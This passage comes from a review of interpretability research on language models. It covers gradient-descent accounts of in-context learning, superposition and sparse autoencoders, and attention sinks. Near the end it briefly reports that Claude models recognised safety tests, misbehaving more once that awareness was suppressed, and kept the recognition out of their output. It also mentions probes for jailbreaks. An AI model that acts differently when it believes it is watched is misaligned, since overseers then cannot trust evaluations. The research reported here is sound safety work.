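2. Multiplying these by the values 2 and 4 gives 6 and 24, which add up to 30.
3. Multiplying by η/N, which is 0.05, gives 1.5.

The two procedures multiply the same numbers in a different order. (In the paper's version, the layer writes −1.5 and a final step reverses the sign.)

The layer can also subtract the new predictions for the two examples from their outputs, leaving errors of 1.5 and 3. A second identical layer then adds 1.125 to the prediction, for a total of 2.625, as a second step of gradient descent would.

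### What the trained networks learned

This construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single linear attention layer on problems with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the construction. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones left the error unchanged, and the trained and constructed layers got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those used in training. This is strong evidence because it covers both the weights and behaviour outside the training range.

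However, the set-up allowed few other results. One layer of linear attention can do little useful with the examples except add up products of their inputs and outputs. Garg and colleagues had used an average of these products as a simple baseline, and it equals one step of gradient descent from zero, apart from the step size. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* that the best such layer takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which also rescales the step in each direction to suit the inputs the network usually sees.

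The match was looser in deeper networks. Those with two and five layers did better than two and five steps of plain gradient descent, respectively, so von Oswald's team modified the candidate algorithm to transform the inputs at each step. They fitted the strength of this transformation to the networks, so the match could have come from the fitting alone. But the modified algorithm still predicted the networks' errors well on inputs from new distributions, although less well for the five-layer network far from its training range.

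Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, found that the algorithm that best described a network depended on its depth. A one-layer network was closest to one step of gradient descent, but the fit was poor. Networks with two to four layers behaved more like ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and networks with at least eight layers behaved more like least squares, which solves for the best fit directly. In the example above, least squares would give a weight of 2 and the correct answer, 6. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that the networks use a second-order method, which takes the curvature of the error into account, instead of gradient descent. As with modular addition, researchers disagreed about the toy networks themselves.

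### From regression to language models

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process", but hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, complains that readers can easily take the paper's abstract to be about GPT, although the experiments used small models trained on toy problems.

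Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, took the idea to two pretrained GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. They also removed the softmax in their derivation, and then rewrote a head's attention to the examples as a change to a weight matrix:

output = (W + ΔW)q,

where q is the query and ΔW is a sum of products of values and keys, one for each token in the examples. Gradient descent changes a linear layer by a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of the values. The team therefore called the values "meta-gradients" and described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning.

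This algebra holds for any linear attention layer, even one with random weights. In von Oswald's construction, the values are the errors of a model's predictions, but Dai's derivation gives no reason to think the values in a pretrained model are errors. The case that GPT performs gradient descent therefore depends on the experiments.

The team fine-tuned the key and value matrices of each model on up to 32 examples, in a single pass, and compared the result with putting the same examples in the prompt. They used six text classification tasks and four measures:

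- **Predictions.** Fine-tuning corrected some of the answers that the models got wrong without examples. Prompting also corrected 86% of these in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
- **Attention outputs.** The changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to these outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.186 in the smaller model and 0.225 in the larger one. This measure is 1 for changes in the same direction and about 0 for random ones.
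- **Attention within the question.** In the smaller model, the similarity to the prompted model's attention was 0.338 before fine-tuning and 0.442 after it. In the larger one, it rose from 0.355 to 0.434.
- **Attention to the examples.** The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.193 and 0.214, compared with about 0 for random attention.

Dai and colleagues regarded these results as strong evidence. The first result is weak evidence, because two methods that are often right will often be right on the same questions. On one sentiment task, the smaller model with examples in its prompt answered 92.7% of all questions correctly, so its 91.8% on the questions that fine-tuning had corrected is unsurprising. The measure also leaves out questions that only prompting corrected, and prompting raised accuracy on this task much more than fine-tuning, which raised it only from 70.5% to 73.9%.

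The other measures mostly show more similarity than random numbers would produce. This is an easy standard to meet, since a prompt's effect on a network's activations isn't random under any serious rival explanation.

The team also designed a form of attention modelled on gradient descent with momentum, a common refinement that averages over recent steps. It raised average few-shot accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7% in a model with 350 million parameters. But the design also gives more weight to recent tokens, which the team notes was already known to help language models, so the improvement is weak evidence about how ordinary attention works.

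### The same measures on untrained models

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) re-examined this evidence using the 1.3-billion-parameter model and found a flaw in the measure for attention outputs. Dai's team had scaled all the output vectors to the same length before subtracting the original output, which can make unrelated changes look similar. If two random changes are each about 1.7 times as long as the original vector, the measure gives 0.25 instead of 0. Without the scaling, average similarity in the model fell from 0.187 to 0.102. Deutch's team also changed the measure for attention within the question to compare the changes in attention instead of the attention itself.

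They then applied both corrected measures to a model with the same design but random weights. This untrained model cannot learn in context, so any similarity to fine-tuning must come from something else. The table gives results for the five tasks on which they compared the two models.

| Task | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Attention, trained | Attention, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
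| Sentiment, two labels (SST2) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Sentiment, five labels (SST5) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Review sentiment (MR) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Inference (CB) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained model scored at least as high as the trained one on four of the five tasks. For changes in attention, the trained model scored higher on three tasks, with by far the largest gap on SST5. The paper's summary that untrained models achieve comparable scores is fair for attention outputs but too strong for changes in attention. The scores are averages over three runs, so the smallest differences mean little.

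### What a control on an untrained model shows

If a trained and an untrained model get the same score, the score is not evidence that the trained model has learned gradient descent. The trained model may still have learned it, though. Both measures assume that every layer performs gradient descent in a particular way, as Deutch and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that did this in only a few layers could get a low score.

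When the trained model clearly scores higher, as on SST5, training must have contributed to the similarity. But models also acquire function vector heads through training, and these respond to the examples too. To distinguish gradient descent from a mechanism like this, researchers need a test on which the two should give different results.

Deutch's team found that prompting and fine-tuning must differ in how information flows between layers. When a model reads a prompt, only earlier layers can affect a given layer. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. The team devised a variant of gradient descent that updates each layer using only a prediction read from that layer. With this variant, average similarity in the trained model rose from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs and from 0.267 to 0.336 for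 changes in attention.

They suggest that a weaker form of the hypothesis might therefore hold, but warn that the variant also makes larger updates, which could have raised the scores. They also compared these scores with those of untrained models under ordinary gradient descent. Untrained models might score higher under the variant too, so a proper control would test them with it.

### Example order and outputs in LLaMA-7B

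Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared the results of the two processes. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. In the worked example, (2, 4) followed by (1, 2) also gives a weight of 0.5. The researchers gave Meta's LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied much more when the examples were in the prompt than when the model was fine-tuned on them, whether by standard gradient descent or by two common variants. Tests on GPT-J and Qwen-7B gave similar results.

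Deutch and colleagues replied that applying gradient descent to one example at a time, as Dai's team had done, easily removes this discrepancy. The order of the examples can then affect the result. If the second example were (2, 6), one pass with a step size of 0.1 would give a weight of 1.32 in one order and 1.28 in the other.

Shen and colleagues tested variants that can depend on the order of examples, and prompting was still more sensitive to order. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes, took their first measurement after 20, and found that sensitivity fell as training continued. Dai's hypothesis concerns a single pass, when order should matter more. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an exact equivalence with standard gradient descent, but weaker evidence against equivalence with the version that processes one example at a time.

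Shen's team also compared the ten most likely next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned either the whole model or, following the toy results, only the value matrix of one middle or late layer. Prompting and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders. However, most pairs of models fine-tuned with different settings also shared few tokens, although all of them had learned by gradient descent. The low overlap between prompting and fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that in-context learning is gradient descent.

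After fine-tuning on eight examples, LLaMA-7B classified 42% of news articles correctly. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which the team describes as comparable to its accuracy when prompted with far fewer examples. They suggest that examples in a prompt help the model identify a task it can already do, so it has less to learn.

They also object, less convincingly, that von Oswald's construction requires more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. But as von Oswald's team had pointed out, only certain products of the matrices matter, which means many other weights would produce the same result.

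Defenders of the toy result can also reply that it concerns a different kind of gradient descent. Deutch's team distinguishes the toy networks, which adjust a small linear model represented in their activations, from Dai's hypothesis, in which a language model adjusts itself. Evidence against Dai's hypothesis therefore doesn't rule out the toy account, and Shen's team accepts that it could not check every part of LLaMA for such a small model. The defenders' reply makes the toy account harder to refute but also harder to apply, because researchers testing it would have to specify what small model GPT-J is fitting when it completes "Egypt:" with "Cairo".

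### Work since 2024

*From Words to Numbers* (2024) tested how well models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 solve regression problems given as examples in a prompt. It said that the extent to which pretrained transformers implement gradient descent is debated. Theorists have continued to extend the toy result. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), for example, proposes that transformers with ordinary softmax attention may learn to classify by a form of gradient descent.

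Some summaries still describe the result in general terms. *Context Collapse* (2026) introduces it by saying that transformers emulate gradient-based learning, although the studies it then describes are of regression. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is more careful. It notes that the regression set-up deliberately removes the meaning of language, and stresses that the algorithm a network learns depends on the prompts it saw in training. This dependence is a reason to doubt that the result carries over to models trained on ordinary text, which can reduce their loss in many ways other than learning a method of regression, as a network trained only on regression prompts must.

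Gao and Gao provide more direct evidence. They looked for a step resembling gradient descent in three pretrained models and did not find one. But their tasks only required copying a label from the prompt, so a model might still use something closer to gradient descent when it has to estimate a number.

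## Superposition and the tools built on it

A toy model can also influence research on large models by shaping the tools researchers use. One such toy model concerns superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. After the toy model appeared in 2022, researchers put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, which look for features stored this way.

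The toy model addressed the puzzle of why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition would explain such neurons, because a network with 1,000 neurons and far more than 1,000 concepts to represent has to share neurons between concepts.

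### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then restore it. The input x is a list of numbers, one per feature, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses x into fewer dimensions, and its transpose expands the result again:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and the entries of WᵀW measure how much these directions overlap.

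In one experiment, the network had to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

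Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31. The others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. Suppose every direction has length one and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. Then WᵀWx is

(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

An offset of −0.31 cancels the false signal at the two neighbours, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Feature 1 comes out at 0.69 and the others at zero. The network can make up the missing 0.31 by lengthening the directions and adjusting the offsets.

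The method fails if features 1 and 3 are both active. Their sum points toward feature 2, and the five values are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the offset and ReLU, only feature 2 remains, which was inactive. But if each feature is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active together in only about 8% of inputs. The network therefore gains more from storing five features than it loses through such errors.

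The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space can grow exponentially with its number of dimensions. A large model's residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so it could hold far more features than it has dimensions, with little interference between the features.

The two main assumptions, that features are directions and that few are active at once, need separate evidence in language models. Elhage and colleagues generated data made of sparse features and trained the network to reproduce them, so the experiment shows what a network does with such data but not whether language has this form. They wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They cited other evidence that features are directions, such as word embeddings in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". They also had no settled definition of a feature, and their working definition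 was a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this was slightly circular.

### Other explanations of polysemantic neurons

Neurons can respond to several features without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one possibility, in which features have perpendicular directions that don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two perpendicular features lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many dimensions as features.

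In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. He had helped popularise the older view. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a pointed V shape, because it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function and another 7% have two related ones.

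Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Better tools account for some of this increase, but it also depends on what counts as a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines this too loosely. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns against treating 1.7% and 90% as directly comparable.

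Someone determined to find a single theme in a neuron's activity will often find one, so the descriptions need testing on new text. Goodfire has since reported automated descriptions that predict when neurons are active, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). Even if most neurons have one meaning, superposition could still occur in the residual stream, where individual coordinates have no special status, so researchers have no reason to expect one feature per coordinate.

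### From the toy model to the sparse autoencoder

If a language model stores features as the toy model does, each of its activations is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover that list. In the standard form, which *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) sets out, it turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

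z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the learned dictionary, and the matching latent gives its strength. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum of the latents).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest latents.

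This objective includes all of the toy model's assumptions. The autoencoder has more latents than the activation has dimensions, it can reconstruct the activation only as a sum of fixed directions, and the objective penalizes the autoencoder for each direction it uses.

Researchers had applied similar dictionaries to language models before Elhage and colleagues published their toy model, and mathematicians had long studied how to recover sparse signals from compressed versions of them. The toy model gave researchers a reason to hope that the directions in the dictionary would be the ones the language model uses.

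### What the tool returns if the assumptions fail

Training a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary even if the model doesn't store its features as sparse directions, and that dictionary may still look sensible.

The toy model's features are independent, but many concepts are not. Suppose a language model has perpendicular directions of length one for "animal" and "elephant", and both are active at strength 1 whenever the text mentions an elephant. Two latents can rebuild this activation with a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing midway between them can do it with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The objective therefore favours a dictionary in which the "animal" latent is off for elephants. A researcher who inspects that latent sees it respond to dogs, horses and fish, and may not notice that it doesn't respond to elephants.

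Researchers call this feature absorption. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists it among the flaws of sparse autoencoders. The post also reports that latents with an apparently clear meaning often stay off when that meaning is present.

The objective also cannot represent a feature that needs two or more dimensions as a single unit. It can represent the circle of weekdays only as separate directions, which someone has to group to see the circle.

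Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretable latents do not show that the dictionary is the only possible one. Training yields a sparse description that reconstructs the activations well, but quite different descriptions might do equally well. Mathematical results on this kind of problem show that data cannot identify the true underlying variables without further assumptions.

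### Recognisable features in language models

In 2023 Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a small one-layer language model. The autoencoder found more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and web requests. Human evaluators rated these features much easier to interpret than single neurons, according to Diario TI's *Método pionero de Anthropic busca desglosar redes neuronales complejas*. Another team described similar findings in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

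Anthropic then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model people were using for real work. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) describes features for immunology, coding errors, deception and the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic added the bridge's direction to the model's internal vectors for every word, Claude kept bringing up the bridge regardless of the question.

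This is better evidence than a label that fits, because it shows that the direction affects the output in the expected way. It doesn't show that the direction is one of the model's basic units. A direction that mixed "Golden Gate Bridge" with "San Francisco" and "suspension bridges" might have had a similar effect. So might a direction that researchers found by comparing prompts about the bridge with other prompts.

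### Tests with random weights and known features

Researchers usually score latents automatically, since there are too many to check by hand. A language model describes the text that activates a latent, and the score measures how well the description predicts the latent's activity on other text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders can score about as well on transformers with random weights as on trained ones.

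One likely reason is that text is already sparse before any model processes it. Each position holds a single token, and even a random network passes on some information about which one. A latent that responds to the word "London" is easy to describe and would score highly, but it could come from the text alone. High average scores are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary contains features the model learned, but a specific feature can be better evidence. For example, it would be surprising to find a feature for coding errors in an untrained network.

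Another test uses artificial data, so that researchers can compare the dictionary with the true features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four current designs this way in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. A dictionary could do this by capturing a few strong features and missing the rest, or by learning directions that each mix several features. Either way, it could reconstruct the activations fairly well without finding most of the features that produced them. This result is awkward for defenders of the method because the true features in this test exist and are known.

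In real models, sparse autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls this error significant and says it "shows no signs of going away". The unexplained part may be noise, or it may contain features that don't fit the autoencoders' assumptions. DeepMind's researchers couldn't tell which from the size of the error, so they turned to practical tasks.

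### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They used activations from layer 20 of Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They had 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for a harder test, drawn from other datasets and using different jailbreaks. This test also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

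They compared a dense linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, with a sparse probe, which uses only 1 to 50 of the autoencoder's latents. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on the harder test because, if the latents matched real concepts, a few of them should capture harmful intent and leave out accidental features of the training data.

The results contradicted this. The dense probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and over 0.999 on the harder test. The best single latent did worse. Sparse probes with at least five latents were almost perfect on familiar prompts but declined more than the dense probe on unfamiliar ones.

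The team suspected that the original autoencoders had been trained on too little chat data, so they trained them further on the model's own conversations. This improved the results but did not close the gap. They also trained dense probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions instead of the real activations. With the original autoencoders, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. So the autoencoders had lost some information that was useful on the unfamiliar prompts.

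The comparison was unfair to the autoencoders in one respect. Their latents had revealed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as text ending in brackets. The team removed these differences before training either kind of probe, so the dense probe also benefited. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by another group, found that simpler methods could also uncover such problems.

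That study covered many more datasets and reached a similar conclusion. Sparse autoencoders sometimes performed best on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says the researchers were repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that vanished once they had found a strong baseline. This pattern is more worrying because most earlier successes came from studies of a single example, with comparisons of varying quality.

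The dense probe worked almost perfectly by reading a single direction, as the toy model would predict for a feature. The autoencoder is built on the assumption that such directions exist, but none of its latents worked as well as the probe. Harmful intent may not be a basic feature, though, and the probe's direction may be a mixture of many basic features. Smith and colleagues considered this possibility and could not tell whether the autoencoder had failed to learn a feature or there was no such feature to learn.

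Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the test itself, arguing that even a perfect decomposition might not help a sparse probe generalise, because generalisation depends on whether a few concepts are enough for the task. The objection has merit, and DeepMind's team had also become less sure that an ideal autoencoder should win. But the team had seen several other failures, in its own work and in that of others, and argued that it should not be so hard to find uses for an important advance.

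### A useful tool with a doubtful assumption

A sparse autoencoder can be useful even if the model it describes has no fixed set of true features. Similarly, an analyst can sort customers into seven clusters without believing that exactly seven kinds of customer exist. Marks said he had always treated sparse autoencoders as "fancy clustering" loosely connected to the model's mechanisms. He expected that if interpretability was useful at all, vague interpretability would be useful.

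Marks gave the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies on their gender. He and his colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the latents related to gender and remove them, without labelled data that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. He accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but maintains that the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

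Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that when researchers know which concept they want to detect or change, sparse autoencoders work less well than linear probes and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour). He calls them "pretty great" for generating ideas when researchers don't know what is going on. DeepMind credits sparse autoencoders with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a goal that researchers had hidden in a model.

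This defence is convincing about the usefulness of sparse autoencoders. Researchers can test a good idea from one by other methods, so it doesn't matter much whether the tool's assumptions are true. But those assumptions still affect which ideas researchers get. Because the tool describes everything as a short sum of directions, researchers who explore with it are more likely to come up with mechanisms made of such directions, and they have no list of what it left out.

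### How the laboratories changed course

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They did not call the tool useless, but they thought the field had invested somewhat too much in it, and they recommended studying its limitations instead of making small improvements to its reconstruction scores.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, explains what the team thought had gone wrong. They had spent much of 2024 trying to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer latents, but learned little because nobody knew what a smaller error implied about understanding a model. In effect, they were measuring how well the tool met its own training objective, from which they could have learned about language models only if the assumptions behind it were right.

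The team now recommends choosing a practical task with a measurable result and trying simple methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed to misbehave 0% of the time, but it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

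Critics see a drawback in this approach. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every method has to beat simple alternatives on a practical task, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

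Anthropic kept working on decomposing models for longer. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the previous year, it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not mention in its written reasoning.

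One of Anthropic's newer tools describes activations in words instead of using a dictionary of directions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the tool to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The team confirmed these findings by other methods, which was necessary because training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true ones.

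Natural language autoencoders rely on the assumption that a short text can capture what matters in an activation, not on the older assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions. The Jacobian lens, another recent Anthropic tool, stays closer to the older assumption. It reads out the concepts at each layer through a single linear map, and so does an improved version that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*.

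## Mechanisms found in large models before any toy model showed them

Researchers can study what a search guided by toy models can miss by looking at mechanisms that were discovered directly in large models. These include function vector heads, attention sinks, massive activations, and the procedure Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decide where to break a line of text.

### Attention sinks

As a transformer generates text, it stores the vectors it needs to attend to earlier tokens. Keeping only the most recent vectors saves memory. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, keeping the vectors for the latest 1,024. The model's perplexity rose to 5,158. (A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.) When they kept the vectors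 for the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

In Llama-2-7B, heads in all but the first two layers put much of their attention on the first token. Tokens that draw attention this way are called attention sinks. A book's opening words are unlikely to matter that much tens of thousands of tokens later. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content.

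"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" traces attention sinks, the early tokens that draw heavy attention whatever their content, to softmax. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its attention somewhere, and every later position can see the first token. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the first token, and the vector it reads there is close to zero, it adds very little to the residual stream. If the first token is then dropped from memory, softmax scales up the other weights tenfold, and the head adds ten times as much irrelevant information.

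Other researchers had seen the pattern earlier. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that in the middle layers of BERT, an early Google language model, over half the attention went to a token that only separates pieces of text. It suggests that attention heads attend to this token when their usual function doesn't apply to the input. But *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) notes that many studies of attention left such tokens out.

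Attention sinks had already appeared in a toy model, though the researchers were looking for something else. In their 2021 study of two-layer transformers on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues wrote that heads sometimes use certain tokens as a "default or resting position". The vectors at these positions are small, so the team scaled the attention in their diagrams by vector size, which made the resting positions hard to see. The scaling was sensible for studying what induction heads copy.

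### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a few activations in the residual stream that are far larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, more than 10,000 times the median of 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 activations were this extreme. These always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30.

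Setting these four massive activations to zero reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. The model needs these activations, but they act as constants and carry almost no information about the text.

Massive activations are easy to miss with the usual tools because their values hardly differ from one prompt to another. A researcher who ablates components by replacing them with their averages would conclude that massive activations do nothing, and activation patching would probably miss them too. Researchers already knew about outlier features, which are dimensions with large values at many tokens, but in the two LLaMA2 models Sun's team checked, none of these coincided with the massive activations.

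The massive activations also help explain attention sinks, because in the layers after they appear, attention heads concentrate on the tokens that have them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations in Google's Gemma 3 exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common number format, and caused calculations to fail.

### Toy models of sinks

A year after Xiao's team named attention sinks, Guo, Pai and colleagues reproduced them in a toy model (*Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, 2024). They generated strings in which most characters are drawn at random based on the previous character, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But after a "t", "e" or space, the next character copies the one two places back, so "he" is followed by another "h".

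Guo and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with a single head on strings that combined random tokens with copied ones. The MLP learned the random part and the head learned the copying. When there was nothing to copy, the head attended to the start token, whose value vector had become very small. Ablating the head ruined the copying but did not affect the random part. They describe such a head as active in some contexts and dormant in others.

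The toy model also suggests why sinks become so extreme. A dormant head does the least harm by attending to a token with a small value vector, so training increases its attention to that token. The extra attention pushes the vector closer to zero. For a simplified version of the model, the team proved that the start token's attention score grows roughly as ½ log t, where t is training time. Each increase of 1 therefore takes about seven times as long as the last.

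They then tested the toy model's predictions in large models. One attention head in Llama 2 7B was active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles, and removing it did much more harm on code. During the training of OLMo-7B, an open model, attention to the sinks rose as their value vectors shrank. The toy model also predicted that a sink would get almost the same score from every other token. The team confirmed this in OLMo and had not seen it reported before. They considered the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive.

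The sinks in the toy model are weak evidence because the team chose the task to produce them. The equal scores are better evidence because researchers had not built this property into the toy model, and the toy model led them to it in large models.

Other toy models suggest different reasons for sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that a one-layer softmax model must form a sink to solve a task in which the head should act only at certain tokens. A model with ReLU attention, whose weights need not add up to one, solves the task without a sink. In an even simpler model, *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds that training with softmax tends to concentrate attention on a few tokens, so sinks could form even if heads had no need to switch off.

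Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force attention weights to add up to one. Language models with up to a billion parameters then formed no sinks. This is good evidence that softmax matters, but both toy explanations predict this result. The Llama head that is dormant only on prose is easier to explain if sinks work as an off switch.

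A toy model built after a discovery can also narrow later research. *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* (2025) uses Guo's task to test new forms of attention meant to prevent sinks. If sinks in language models have other causes as well, a design that works on this task may not work in those models.

### What the toy models explain about massive activations

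Guo and colleagues found massive activations in toy models with three or more layers, but not in those with one or two. The massive activations disappeared when the team switched from Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, to plain stochastic gradient descent, but the attention sinks remained.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, usually MLPs. These MLPs multiply two weighted sums, so a token's vector that points in a particular direction can make both sums large and their product enormous. The residual stream carries the result forward until a late block cancels it. Guo's toy model also produces large activations, but its MLPs don't multiply two sums, so the cause is probably different.

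The same team suppressed massive activations by changing how the model normalises its vectors, and the sinks remained. They could suppress either the activations or the sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. This is compatible with the collapse of LLaMA2-7B, since a trained model may depend on constants that a model trained differently would not need. In October 2026, Mao, Chen and colleagues still described the mechanism as poorly understood (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*). They found that a single number in the input to one MLP controls whether a token develops massive activations.

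### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict where a line ends, a language model has to count characters, although it receives only tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

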